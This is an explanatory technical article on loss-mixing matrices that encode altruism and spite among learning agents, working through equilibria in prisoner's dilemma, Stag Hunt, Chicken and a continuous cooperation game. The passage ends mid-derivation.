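# Mixing agents' losses through a social-preference matrix: how weights on others' losses change equilibria and learning

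## What a loss-mixing matrix is and how it encodes altruism and spite

A loss-mixing matrix is a table of weights that changes what each agent in a group tries to minimize. An agent is anything that chooses actions and adjusts its choices with experience. Much of the recent work is in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where the agents are computer programs that learn by trial and error alongside one another. Each agent starts with its own loss, a number it tries to make small. The matrix replaces that number with a weighted sum of all the agents' losses. Depending on the weights, an agent will either ignore the others or accept a higher loss of its own to help or hurt them.

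Agents' losses are mixed because agents who each look after only their own loss can end up with an outcome that is bad for all of them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, mention farmers who routinely give antibiotics to their animals. Each farmer benefits, but society is left with more resistant bacteria. If every farmer bore a share of everyone else's losses, the practice would be less attractive to them. The matrix records how much of each agent's loss every agent bears.

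### A prisoner's dilemma in rewards and losses

In Willis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives the other agent 3 points, and defecting gives oneself 1 point. These two rules produce the following rewards (agent 1's comes first).

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

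A loss is a reward with the sign reversed, so mutual cooperation gives each agent a loss of −3 and mutual defection a loss of −1. It doesn't matter that these losses are negative, because adding the same constant to every loss doesn't change how any agent ranks the outcomes.

Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 gets 1 point more by defecting (4 instead of 3 if agent 2 cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if agent 2 defects). Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. The same holds for agent 2, so both defect. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each agent gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. The total loss, the sum of all agents' original losses, is −2 at the equilibrium and −6 under mutual cooperation.

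A game is a social dilemma if each agent can gain by defecting, but all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Willis and colleagues add a third condition, that each switch from defecting to cooperating must raise the group's total whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because each switch adds 2 points. They call a dilemma strict if an agent always gains by defecting, as it does here, and partial if it gains only when the others make certain choices.

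Theorists often compare equilibria across games using the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss, so 1 is ideal. This ratio makes sense only for positive losses, and it depends on which reward counts as zero loss. If each loss is 5 minus the reward, the prisoner's dilemma has a price of anarchy of 8/4 = 2. If each loss is 10 minus the reward, the same game has a price of anarchy of 18/14, or about 1.3. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, point out that rescaling the payoffs leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant to them does not.

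A learning program usually adjusts a strategy, such as a probability of cooperating or the settings of a neural network that chooses moves, rather than picking an action directly. If two agents cooperate with probabilities p1 and p2, agent 1's expected loss is p1 − 3p2 − 1. An independent learner updates its own strategy to lower its own objective and treats the other agents as part of the environment. If agent 1 learns this way, only the first term affects its updates. Its loss rises by 1 for each unit of p1, so it pushes p1 down to zero. All the benefit of cooperation is in the larger term, −3p2, which agent 1 doesn't control.

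Independent learning has a further difficulty in richer games. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) describes each independent learner's environment as non-stationary, meaning that it keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. This hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best against every strategy the other player might move towards.

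### Reading the matrix

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, stack the losses of n agents in a column f and write the mixed losses as f^A = A^T f. The T stands for the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Written out, agent i's mixed loss is

A_1i f_1 + A_2i f_2 + … + A_ni f_n.

A_ji is the weight of agent j's loss in agent i's objective. Column i contains all the weights in agent i's objective, and row j contains the weight that each agent places on agent j's loss. The transpose is easy to omit. Willis and colleagues also use rows for the agent that gives and columns for the agent that receives, but they write the product without a transpose, which changes the result when the matrix is not symmetric.

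In a three-agent example, Gemp and colleagues give agent 1 the column 0.9, 0.3, 0.5. One way to fill in the other two columns is this:

| | In agent 1's objective | In agent 2's objective | In agent 3's objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Loss of agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Loss of agent 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose that the agents' original losses are 2, 4 and 6. The mixed losses are:

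- agent 1: 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.0
- agent 2: 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 + 0 × 6 = 2.6
- agent 3: 0 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.4

The mixed losses add up to 12, as the original ones did. Agent 1's loss is now half of that total, because its weights sum to 1.7.

That sum of 1.7 does not affect which outcomes agent 1 prefers. Doubling every number in a column doubles the agent's objective but does not change its ranking of outcomes, although an agent that follows the slope of its objective would take longer steps. Equilibria therefore depend on the proportions between an agent's weights. The relative weight r is the weight an agent puts on one other agent's loss divided by the weight on its own. Agent 1 has r = 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 towards agent 2 and r = 5/9 towards agent 3. Agent 3 has r = 1/5 towards agent 2 and is indifferent to agent 1.

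### Selfishness, altruism, spite and teams

With two agents, a few small matrices cover the basic attitudes.

| Attitude | Rows of A | Agent 1 minimises | Agent 2 minimises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish (r = 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | f_1 | f_2 |
| Equal concern (r = 1) | (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2) | the average loss | the average loss |
| One-sided altruism (agent 1 has r = 1/2) | (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) | f_1 + f_2/2 | f_2/2 |
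| Mutual spite (r = −1/2) | (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 2f_1 − f_2 | 2f_2 − f_1 |

When all agents are selfish, the matrix is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When n agents care equally about everyone's losses, every entry is 1/n. In the one-sided case, agent 2 is still as selfish as before, because halving its objective doesn't change its choices.

Teams appear as blocks in the matrix. If agents 1 and 2 each have the row (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and agents 3 and 4 each have the row (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), every agent minimises its own team's average loss and ignores the other team's. If the rows are instead (3/4, 3/4, −1/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, −1/4, 3/4, 3/4), the two teams become rivals, and each agent has r = 1 towards its teammate and r = −1/3 towards each opponent.

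In the prisoner's dilemma, putting a relative weight of r on the other agent's loss changes the slope that agent 1 follows from 1 to 1 − 3r, so cooperating becomes dominant once r exceeds 1/3. Spite, a negative r, makes defecting more attractive. At r = −1/2, defecting is worth 2.5 points to agent 1, because it gains 1 point itself and values the other agent's 3-point loss at 1.5.

The algebra allows r to exceed 1, but most models cap it there. An example in Bergstrom (2009), *Ethics, Evolution, and Games Among Family and Neighbors*, suggests why. Two friends can each buy the other a bottle of whisky that costs 80 dollars and that the recipient values at 60. Bergstrom reads "love thy neighbour as thyself" as equal weight on both payoffs, r = 1, and friends who follow that rule don't buy the whisky. Friends who care only about the other's payoff both buy it, and each ends up 20 dollars worse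 off. A friend will buy the bottle if r is above 80/60, which means weighting the other's payoff more than a third above their own.

### Budget balance

Every matrix in the previous examples has rows that sum to one. Researchers call this property budget balance. It means that mixing redistributes losses without changing their total. Agent j's loss f_j enters the mixed losses with the weights A_j1, A_j2, …, A_jn, so if these weights sum to one, its contributions add up to f_j.

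Without such a rule, a group could lower its mixed losses without improving its original ones. For example, a matrix of zeros gives every agent a mixed loss of zero. Gemp and colleagues impose the rule so that an improvement in the mixed game counts as an improvement in the original one. They also forbid negative entries, to keep agents from learning incentives that directly oppose others' interests. Their algorithm, D3C, in which agents adjust the matrix while they learn to play, therefore cannot reach the spiteful matrices above, even though those matrices satisfy the budget-balance rule.

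If all agents place the same relative weight r on each other's losses, dividing the whole matrix by 1 + (n − 1)r balances the budget, provided that number is positive. This fails for two fully spiteful agents, with r = −1. One minimises f_1 − f_2 and the other minimises f_2 − f_1, so their objectives always sum to zero, and no rescaling can make them sum to the original total, f_1 + f_2.

Budget balance also limits one-sided altruism. For agent 1 to have r = 1 towards a selfish agent 2, agent 1 must carry all of its own loss and all of agent 2's. Agent 2 then carries no loss, so it has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. When the agents' attitudes differ, budget balance therefore rules out some combinations of attitudes.

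### Where the weights come from, and their many names

The two-person version dates back at least to 1881, when the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined two bargainers who each maximise their own utility plus the other's utility times a coefficient of sympathy. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) name the economist John Ledyard as perhaps the first to publish a model like theirs, though Edgeworth's came more than a century before Ledyard's. Ledyard used his to explain why people in experiments contribute to a common pool when keeping their money would pay better. In biology, Hamilton's rule, as Bergstrom sets it out, says that an organism acts as if to maximise its own fitness plus r times a relative's, where r is their degree of relatedness (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for cousins).

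*Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) tested the range from altruism to spite against human behaviour. Levine fixed the weight on a player's own money at 1 and let the weight on the opponent's money vary from person to person between −1 and 1. Players with a positive weight were called altruistic, those with zero selfish, and those with a negative weight spiteful. Contributions to a common pool suggested positive weights. In ultimatum bargaining, where one player proposes a split of 10 dollars and a refusal leaves both with nothing, people turned down offers that a selfish player would accept, which suggested negative weights. Fixed weights could not fit the bargaining data, so Levine let a player's weight on an opponent depend on how altruistic the player believed that opponent to be. A matrix of constants is therefore a simplification for people, though it can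 be exact for a program whose designer sets the weights.

Later papers use the same linear form with a confusing variety of parameters. Chen and colleagues blend an agent's own cost with the social cost. Apt and Schäfer add a multiple α of the total payoff to each agent's payoff, and define a game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which some best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium. They also show that their form is equivalent, after rescaling, to that of Chen and colleagues and to two others, one by Chen and Kempe and one by Caragiannis and colleagues. Willis and colleagues use the share s of its own reward that an agent keeps, with the rest split equally among the other agents. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) uses an angle θ, the social value orientation, which is a measure from psychology.

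| Parameter | Agent i's objective, as a loss | r towards each other agent | Value for r = 1/3, two agents | Value for r = 1, two agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism level α, Chen and colleagues | (1 − α) × own + α × total | α | 0.33 | 1 |
| α in the selfishness level, Apt and Schäfer | own + α × total | α/(1 + α) | 0.5 | none (infinite) |
| β, Chen and Kempe | (1 − β) × own + (β/n) × total | β/(n − (n − 1)β) | 0.5 | 1 |
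| ξ, Caragiannis and colleagues | (1 − ξ) × own + ξ × sum of others | ξ/(1 − ξ) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Retained share s, Willis and colleagues | s × own + (1 − s) × average of others | (1 − s)/((n − 1)s) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Angle θ, *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* | cos θ × own + sin θ × average of others | tan θ/(n − 1) | 18.4° | 45° |

A value of 0.5 can therefore mean equal concern or only a third as much, depending on the paper. The retained share s also runs in the opposite direction, so a higher s means less altruism. In the first row, r = α holds only where the social cost equals the sum of the individual costs, and Chen and colleagues also allow it to be smaller.

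Ignoring group size is the more serious mistake. For two agents the angle converts as r = tan θ, so 45° means equal concern. In a group of five, an agent at 45° gives each of the other four a weight of only 1/4, because the formula uses their average. For a fixed retained share, r also shrinks as the group grows, so s = 0.75 gives r = 1/3 between two agents but r = 1/12 among five. Equal concern requires s = 1/n. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), which extends the retained share to games with many steps, notes that at this value every agent in effect maximises a shared team reward.

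Some social preferences that look like weights cannot be written as a matrix. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) also give their agents a social value orientation, but they use the angle as a target. The agent computes an angle from the ratio of the others' average reward to its own and is penalized for any distance from its preferred angle, so the conversion r = tan θ does not apply. Suppose an agent with a preferred angle of 45° earns 2 while the others average 4. The actual angle is about 63°, so the agent is penalized for the 18° difference and would be better off if the others earned less. An agent with linear weights at 45° would instead benefit from every extra point the others earned.

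Fairness is another such preference. Wei and colleagues start from linear weights, α on one's own reward and 1 − α on the other's (so that α = 1 is selfish here, the reverse of its meaning in Chen and colleagues), and then bend the formula with an exponent ρ:

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 this is ordinary mixing. With α = 1/2, ordinary mixing gives 2 for both the rewards (4, 0) and (2, 2), whereas ρ = 1/2 gives 1 for (4, 0) and 2 for (2, 2). No fixed matrix can capture that difference, because its weights do not depend on who is worse off.

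### Passing a loss on, or taking one on

The same matrix can describe either an agent passing part of its loss to another agent or an agent treating part of another's loss as its own concern.

Willis and colleagues have agents pass on part of their rewards to others. In their example, villagers who log a common forest sign a contract to give part of the wood they cut to their neighbours. Each villager then profits less from overcutting and has a stake in what the others will harvest later. Because rewards are actually transferred, the scheme needs binding agreements and a currency that everyone values equally. Each agent controls its own row of the matrix, as in D3C, where an agent can hand out its own loss but cannot add another agent's loss to its objective.

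An agent takes on others' losses by coming to care about them, and it controls its own column of the matrix. McKee and colleagues describe this with terms from social psychology. People receive a "given matrix" of payoffs from the rules of the game and act on an "effective matrix", which is the same outcomes weighted by their own preferences. This requires no contract or currency. Budget balance is not a natural requirement either, since a neighbour still bears all of their own losses when someone else starts to care about them.

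Whether the weights represent agreements to transfer reward or only attitudes doesn't affect the equilibria, because the agents' choices depend only on f^A. It does affect what the agents end up with. Suppose agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects in the prisoner's dilemma, for rewards of 0 and 4, and both agents have r = 1/3. If each has agreed to pass on a quarter of its reward, agent 1 ends up with 1 and agent 2 with 3. If the weights are only attitudes, they keep 0 and 4. Accordingly, Chen and colleagues evaluate their altruistic agents' equilibria by the original costs, without the altruistic part.

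Willis and colleagues object that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt a built-in concern for others, whereas a transfer can make up for what the agent gives away by changing how the recipient behaves. This objection is fair when agents have different owners, but much weaker when one designer trains the whole group and can give every agent whatever objective seems useful.

### Caring about losses or about satisfaction

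So far, each agent has cared about the others' original losses. An agent could also care about how the others feel overall, which includes how they feel about everyone else. If agents 1 and 2 are each unhappy when the other is, agent 1's unhappiness adds to agent 2's, which in turn adds to agent 1's.

Let U_i be agent i's overall dissatisfaction, and let B be a matrix with zeros on the diagonal whose entry B_ij is the weight agent i puts on agent j's dissatisfaction. Then U = f + BU. Solving for U gives U = (I − B)^-1 f, where I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary mixing again, with A^T = (I − B)^-1, up to a rescaling if one wants a balanced budget. When the series I + B + B² + … converges, it equals the inverse. Its terms account in turn for an agent's own loss, the losses of those it cares about, the losses of those they care about, and so on. If agent 1 puts weight 1/2 on agent 2's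 dissatisfaction, agent 2 puts 1/2 on agent 3's, and all other weights are zero, then agent 1 ends up with a weight of 1/4 on agent 3's loss, even though it puts no direct weight on agent 3's dissatisfaction.

When every agent puts the same weight β on every other agent's loss, the result can be written compactly in terms of S, the sum of all the U_i, and F, the total loss.

1. Each agent has U_i = f_i + β(S − U_i), so (1 + β)U_i = f_i + βS.
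2. Adding this up over all n agents gives S = F/(1 − (n − 1)β).
3. Putting S back into the first line, the weight on each other agent's loss is proportional to β, and the weight on one's own loss to 1 − (n − 2)β.

Hence r = β/(1 − (n − 2)β). With two agents, r is simply β. With more agents, the indirect effects add up, so β = 0.2 gives r = 0.25 among three agents and r = 0.5 among five. Spite is weakened instead, and among three agents β = −0.4 gives r of about −0.29. Agent 1 enjoys agent 2's loss, but agent 3 enjoys it too, and agent 1's dislike of agent 3's enjoyment offsets some of its own.

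The series converges only if |β| < 1/(n − 1). As a positive β approaches this limit, r approaches 1, so within the limit no agent weights another's loss more heavily than its own. Beyond the limit, the equations may still have a solution, but an absurd one. For two agents with β = 2, the solution is U_1 = −(f_1 + 2f_2)/3, which would make agent 1 more content the more it lost.

In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to show when interdependent utilities of this kind determine a unique utility function for each person. In the simplest case, the condition is that the absolute values of each agent's weights on others' satisfaction sum to less than one. If the weights are equal, this gives the same limit of 1/(n − 1) on the size of each weight.

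## Exact equilibria in two-player games

When two agents have two actions each, anyone who knows the payoffs can work out every equilibrium by hand for any mixing matrix. These calculations show exactly how much weight an agent must put on the other's loss before behaviour changes, and when that weight becomes too large.

### When cooperating becomes the better choice

Game theorists use four letters for the rewards in a symmetric two-player dilemma. Each agent gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker's payoff). In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

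An agent with relative weight r tries to maximise its own reward plus r times the other's:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | R + rR | S + rT |
| Agent defects | T + rS | P + rP |

Comparing the two entries in each column gives two conditions.

- Against a cooperator, cooperating is a best response if R + rR ≥ T + rS, which means r ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).
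- Against a defector, it is a best response if S + rT ≥ P + rP, which means r ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

In both fractions, the numerator is what the agent gives up by cooperating and the denominator is what the other agent gains. The rearrangement assumes that R > S and T > P, which means that an agent always benefits when the other one cooperates. In the running example both fractions are 1/3, which matches the threshold in the previous section. Each agent can therefore retain up to 3/4 of its own reward, the figure that Willis and colleagues report for this game.

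Either threshold can exceed 1, in which case even an agent that weights both players' rewards equally would defect. The first exceeds 1 when T + S > 2R and the second when 2P > T + S. In both cases, such an agent defects because one more cooperator would lower the total reward. Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma excludes these games, so equal concern makes cooperation dominant in every two-player game that meets the definition.

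Each agent's own weight has to pass the thresholds. In the running example, if agent 1 has r = 1/2 and agent 2 is selfish, agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects. The total reward rises from 2 to 4, but agent 1's reward falls from 1 to 0.

These thresholds are for a game played once. Willis and colleagues show, by reasoning backwards from the last round, that they also hold when the game is repeated a known number of times. Agents play the last round as they would a single game, whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to play the round before it differently, and so on back to the first. If the agents don't know when the game will end, even selfish ones can sustain cooperation by punishing defectors, so the thresholds may overstate how much altruism is needed.

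### When the two thresholds differ

The thresholds are sensitive to the payoffs. If T rises from 4 to 5 in the running example and the other rewards stay the same, an agent needs r = 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, twice as much as before. Against a defector it needs only r = 1/4, because cooperating still lowers its own reward by 1 but now raises the other agent's by 4.

Between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent wants to do the opposite of what the other does. At r = 1/2 the agents' objectives are:

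| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1.5 |

This game has the structure of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. It has two equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, and a mixed equilibrium in which each agent cooperates with probability 2/3. With equal weights for both agents, the equilibria are as follows.

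| Relative weight of both agents | Equilibria | Total original reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 1/4 | both defect | 2 |
| between 1/4 and 2/3 | one cooperates and one defects | 5 |
| | both cooperate with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r) | about 5.1 at r = 1/2 |
| above 2/3 | both cooperate | 6 |

Moderate altruism therefore brings most of the possible improvement in the total reward, but it may leave one agent worse off. When only one agent cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 5, whereas each would get 1 if both were selfish. These are the final rewards if the weights only describe the agents' attitudes. If the agents have instead agreed to pass on a third of their rewards, which also gives r = 1/2, the cooperator ends up with 1.67 and the defector with 3.33, so both do better than under mutual defection.

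As r rises, a prisoner's dilemma can also become a Stag Hunt before cooperation becomes dominant. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to do what the other does. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the thresholds swap places. An agent needs r of at least 1/4 to cooperate with a cooperator and at least 2/3 to cooperate with a defector. Between those values, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

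In *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, Ito and Tanimoto (2018) sort two-player games by the signs of two differences. T − R is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S is the gain from not being exploited by a defector. If both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only T − R is positive, it is Chicken, and if only P − S is positive, it is a Stag Hunt. If neither is positive, there is no dilemma. They then give each player a share in a relative's payoff, using the same algebra as above but dividing by 1 + r, which keeps R and P fixed. Depending on the payoffs, this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into any of the other three classes.

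The order of the two thresholds determines which game, if any, a prisoner's dilemma passes through between selfish play and full cooperation. Over a common denominator, the threshold against a cooperator minus the threshold against a defector has numerator (T − S)(T + S − R − P). The threshold against a cooperator is therefore higher exactly when T + S > R + P, that is, when the first agent to cooperate adds more to the total payoff than the second. With (T, R, P, S) = (5, 3, 1, 0), the total rises from 2 to 5 to 6, and the game passes through Chicken. With (5, 4, 2, 0), it rises from 4 to 5 to 8, and the game passes through Stag Hunt. In the running example, each cooperator adds 2, so the thresholds coincide and selfish play changes directly to full cooperation.

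### Stag Hunt and Chicken

Some games are already Stag Hunt or Chicken when the agents are selfish. Willis and colleagues construct both using the same payoff values as in their prisoner's dilemma. In all three games, an agent gets 3 points if the other cooperates. It gets 1 more point for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, for choosing the same action as the other agent in Stag Hunt, and for choosing a different action in Chicken.

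| Game | T, R, P, S | r needed against a cooperator | r needed against a defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma (running example) | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a higher T | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with higher T, R and P | 5, 4, 2, 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 4, 1, 0 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chicken | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

Cooperation is dominant only when r is above the higher of the two thresholds, which is 1/2 in both Stag Hunt and Chicken. The prisoner's dilemma in our running example has a lower threshold, even though it is the only one of the three games in which selfish agents always defect.

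The negative thresholds mark how spiteful agents can be before a game loses its higher-reward equilibria. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives an agent with relative weight r an objective of 4 + 4r, while defecting against a cooperator gives it 3. If r is below −1/4, the agent prefers to defect, giving up 1 point of its own reward to reduce the other agent's by 4. The cooperative equilibrium, with a total reward of 8, disappears, leaving mutual defection with a total of 2. In Chicken, an agent with r below −1/4 has no reason to yield to a defector. Selfish agents have equilibria with a total reward of 5, but if both agents have r below −1/4, they both defect and get 0.

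In Stag Hunt, selfish agents already have a cooperative equilibrium, so altruism only makes it safer to choose. An agent does better by cooperating if it thinks the other will cooperate with probability above (1 − 2r)/(2 + 2r). The required probability is 1/2 at r = 0, 1/5 at r = 1/4 and zero at r = 1/2, the dominance threshold. Weights well below that threshold can therefore be enough for cooperation if the agents are not too pessimistic about each other.

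Two measures from the previous section disagree about Stag Hunt. Apt and Schäfer require only that some best outcome for the group be an equilibrium. To compute their selfishness level, they take each profitable departure from such an outcome and divide the agent's gain by the fall in the group's total reward. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 and the total falls by 2, so the level is 1/2, equivalent to r = 1/3. In Chicken, a defector gains 1 and the total falls by 1, so the level is 1, equivalent to r = 1/2. In Stag Hunt, nobody gains by leaving mutual cooperation, so the level is 0. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant, so they count Stag Hunt as unresolved until each agent gives away a third of its reward. They object to the weaker standard because agents may fail to coordinate on the good equilibrium, or may avoid it if they doubt each other. Apt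 and Schäfer's measure therefore suits agents that can agree on a plan beforehand, but agents that meet as strangers need cooperation to be dominant.

### When equal concern is not enough

Two agents with r = 1 both try to maximise the total payoff. The outcome with the highest total is then always an equilibrium, because neither agent can improve on it by changing its own action, but there may also be worse equilibria.

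*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) gives an extreme case with T = 22, R = 21, P = 20 and S = 1. An agent needs a weight r of only 1/20 on the other's payoff to cooperate with a cooperator, but 9.5 to cooperate with a defector. The total payoff is 40 if both defect, 23 if one cooperates and 42 if both cooperate, so with r = 1 neither agent will switch from mutual defection on its own.

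Their model has a large population instead of two agents. Each member is either selfish or fully altruistic, and its payoff depends on the share of the population that cooperates. The selfish members always defect. The altruists choose whatever raises average welfare, and they are indifferent when 17/36 of the population, about 47%, cooperates. This is an equilibrium, but it is also where welfare is lowest. The average payoff there is about 16, which is 20% lower than the 20 that members would get if everyone were selfish. This equilibrium exists only if at least 47% of the population is altruistic, because only altruists cooperate.

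Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can lower equilibrium welfare in this way only if welfare is a convex function of the share that cooperates, meaning that each additional cooperator adds more welfare than the last. Welfare is convex when R + P > S + T, the same condition under which a prisoner's dilemma passes through Stag Hunt. The first cooperators must also reduce welfare, which requires 2P > S + T, so that welfare is lowest at an intermediate share. The 5, 4, 2, 0 game meets the first condition but not the second, so altruists in it cooperate and welfare rises.

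The 20% loss is calculated correctly, but it would be hard to observe because a population that adjusts its behaviour would move away from this equilibrium. If slightly more than 47% of the population cooperated, every altruist would strictly prefer to cooperate, and if slightly fewer did, every altruist would prefer to defect. Altruism would make no difference in the end if the population moved towards defection, but it would bring a gain if the population moved towards cooperation and included enough altruists.

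Other bad equilibria do not depend on such an exact balance. Gemp and colleagues describe a game in which two agents share the total loss equally and each picks one of two actions. If both pick the same action, the total loss is 0. If they pick different actions, it is either −0.75 or −1, depending on who picks which. Both of these last two outcomes are equilibria, because an agent that switched alone would raise the loss to 0. Agents that start from random strategies and follow the slope of their loss downward often end up at −0.75, the worse of the two. Calculating the equilibria identifies both outcomes but does not show which one the agents will reach.

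### Cooperation by degrees

So far, agents have had to choose between cooperating and defecting. Gemp and colleagues recast the prisoner's dilemma so that agents can cooperate to any degree. They did this partly to keep large games manageable. If ten players each decide separately whether to cooperate with every other player, a full payoff table needs 2^90 entries for each player. For two players, the version with smooth loss functions is

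l1 = x1² + (x2 − 1)²

l2 = x2² + (x1 − 1)²

where x1 and x2 are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how much each agent cooperates. The first term is the cost of an agent's own cooperation. The second is the harm it suffers when the other agent does not cooperate fully.

Agent 1 controls only the x1² term of its own loss, so if it is selfish, it sets x1 to 0. Agent 2 likewise sets x2 to 0, and each has a loss of 1. If both chose 1/2, each would have a loss of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

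With a mixing matrix A, agent 1 instead minimises A_11 l1 + A_21 l2. The equilibrium follows in three steps.

1. The terms that depend on x1 are A_11 x1² + A_21 (x1 − 1)².
2. Their slope is 2A_11 x1 + 2A_21 (x1 − 1).
3. Setting the slope to zero gives x1* = A_21/(A_11 + A_21).

In terms of the relative weight r, x1* = r/(1 + r). By the same reasoning, x2* = A_12/(A_12 + A_22). Since x2 does not appear in the formula for x1*, x1* is agent 1's best choice whatever agent 2 does. If no weight is negative and each agent puts positive weight on at least one loss, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

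When both agents have the same relative weight, the results are these:

| Relative weight r | x1* and x2* | Loss of each agent | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (selfish) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 1 (equal concern) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| no weight on own loss | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The lowest possible total is 1, so the last column is also the price of anarchy.

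Agents that care only about each other do as badly as agents that care only about themselves. This is because the more an agent cooperates, the more each further increase adds to its own loss and the less it reduces the other agent's. When x1 is small, a little more cooperation barely raises agent 1's loss and greatly reduces agent 2's. At 1/2 the two effects balance, and beyond that agent 1 loses more than agent 2 gains. The damage is symmetric, so weighting the other agent three times as heavily as oneself is exactly as harmful as weighting it a third as heavily. The running prisoner's dilemma has no such limit on useful cooperation, because cooperating always helps the other agent more than it hurts the cooperator.

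A weight of r = 0.3 changes nothing in the running prisoner's dilemma, because it falls just short of the threshold, but in the continuous game it also lowers the total loss, from 2 to about 1.29. The difference comes from the curved loss functions. An adjustable action is not enough, as a public goods game analysed by Apt and Schäfer shows. Players in that game put any amount of their money into a pot, which is then multiplied and divided equally. With two players and a multiplier of 1.5, each coin contributed costs its owner a net quarter of a coin and gives the other player three quarters. The ratio of the owner's loss to the other player's gain is 1/3 for every coin, so players with r below 1/3 contribute nothing and players with r above 1/3 contribute everything.

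The selfishness level is misleading for the continuous dilemma because it measures only how much altruism is needed to make the best outcome an exact equilibrium. That requires equal concern for both agents (r = 1), which is an infinite level in Apt and Schäfer's units, but r = 1/3 already removes three quarters of the excess loss. The level is infinite because, near the best outcome for the group, a small selfish change brings the agent a real gain but barely affects the total, so the ratio of the gain to the effect on the total has no upper bound. Apt and Schäfer also find an infinite level for Cournot competition, in which firms decide how much to produce.

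Spite has no effect in this game because a selfish agent already plays x = 0, the minimum level of cooperation. In Stag Hunt, selfish agents have a cooperative equilibrium, which spite can eliminate.

### One altruist and one selfish agent

The formula also covers agents with different weights. Suppose agent 1 has r = 1 and agent 2 is selfish. Agent 1 chooses 1/2 and agent 2 chooses 0, which gives these losses:

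- agent 1: (1/2)² + (0 − 1)² = 1.25
- agent 2: 0² + (1/2 − 1)² = 0.25

When both agents were selfish, each had a loss of 1. Now the altruist's loss is 0.25 higher and the selfish agent's is 0.75 lower, so the total falls from 2 to 1.5. This is half the improvement that two altruists would achieve. The selfish agent gains more than the total improvement because the altruist is worse off.

With a selfish partner, r = 1 is still the weight that minimises the total loss. If agent 1 ignored its own loss altogether, it would choose 1. Its loss would then be 2 and agent 2's would be 0, which returns the total to its original value of 2.

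Under budget balance, however, a matrix with exactly these weights would leave agent 2 with no loss to minimise (see the previous section), so agent 2 would have no reason to choose 0 over any other number. Giving agent 1 a slightly smaller weight fixes this. With the rows (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01), agent 1 chooses about 0.497, agent 2 strictly prefers 0, and the losses are almost the same as before.

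### Which outcomes a matrix can reach

That example is at the limit of what a budget-balanced matrix can achieve. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) worked out these limits for the same two-player game in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*. They considered designers who want to repurpose a group of agents for a goal other than minimizing total loss. They picked a target pair (x1, x2), made the goal to minimize the squared distance from it, and asked whether some mixing matrix would make that target the equilibrium.

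Under budget balance the first row of the matrix is (a, 1 − a) and the second is (1 − b, b), where a and b are the shares of their own losses that the two agents keep, both between 0 and 1. The equilibrium formula becomes

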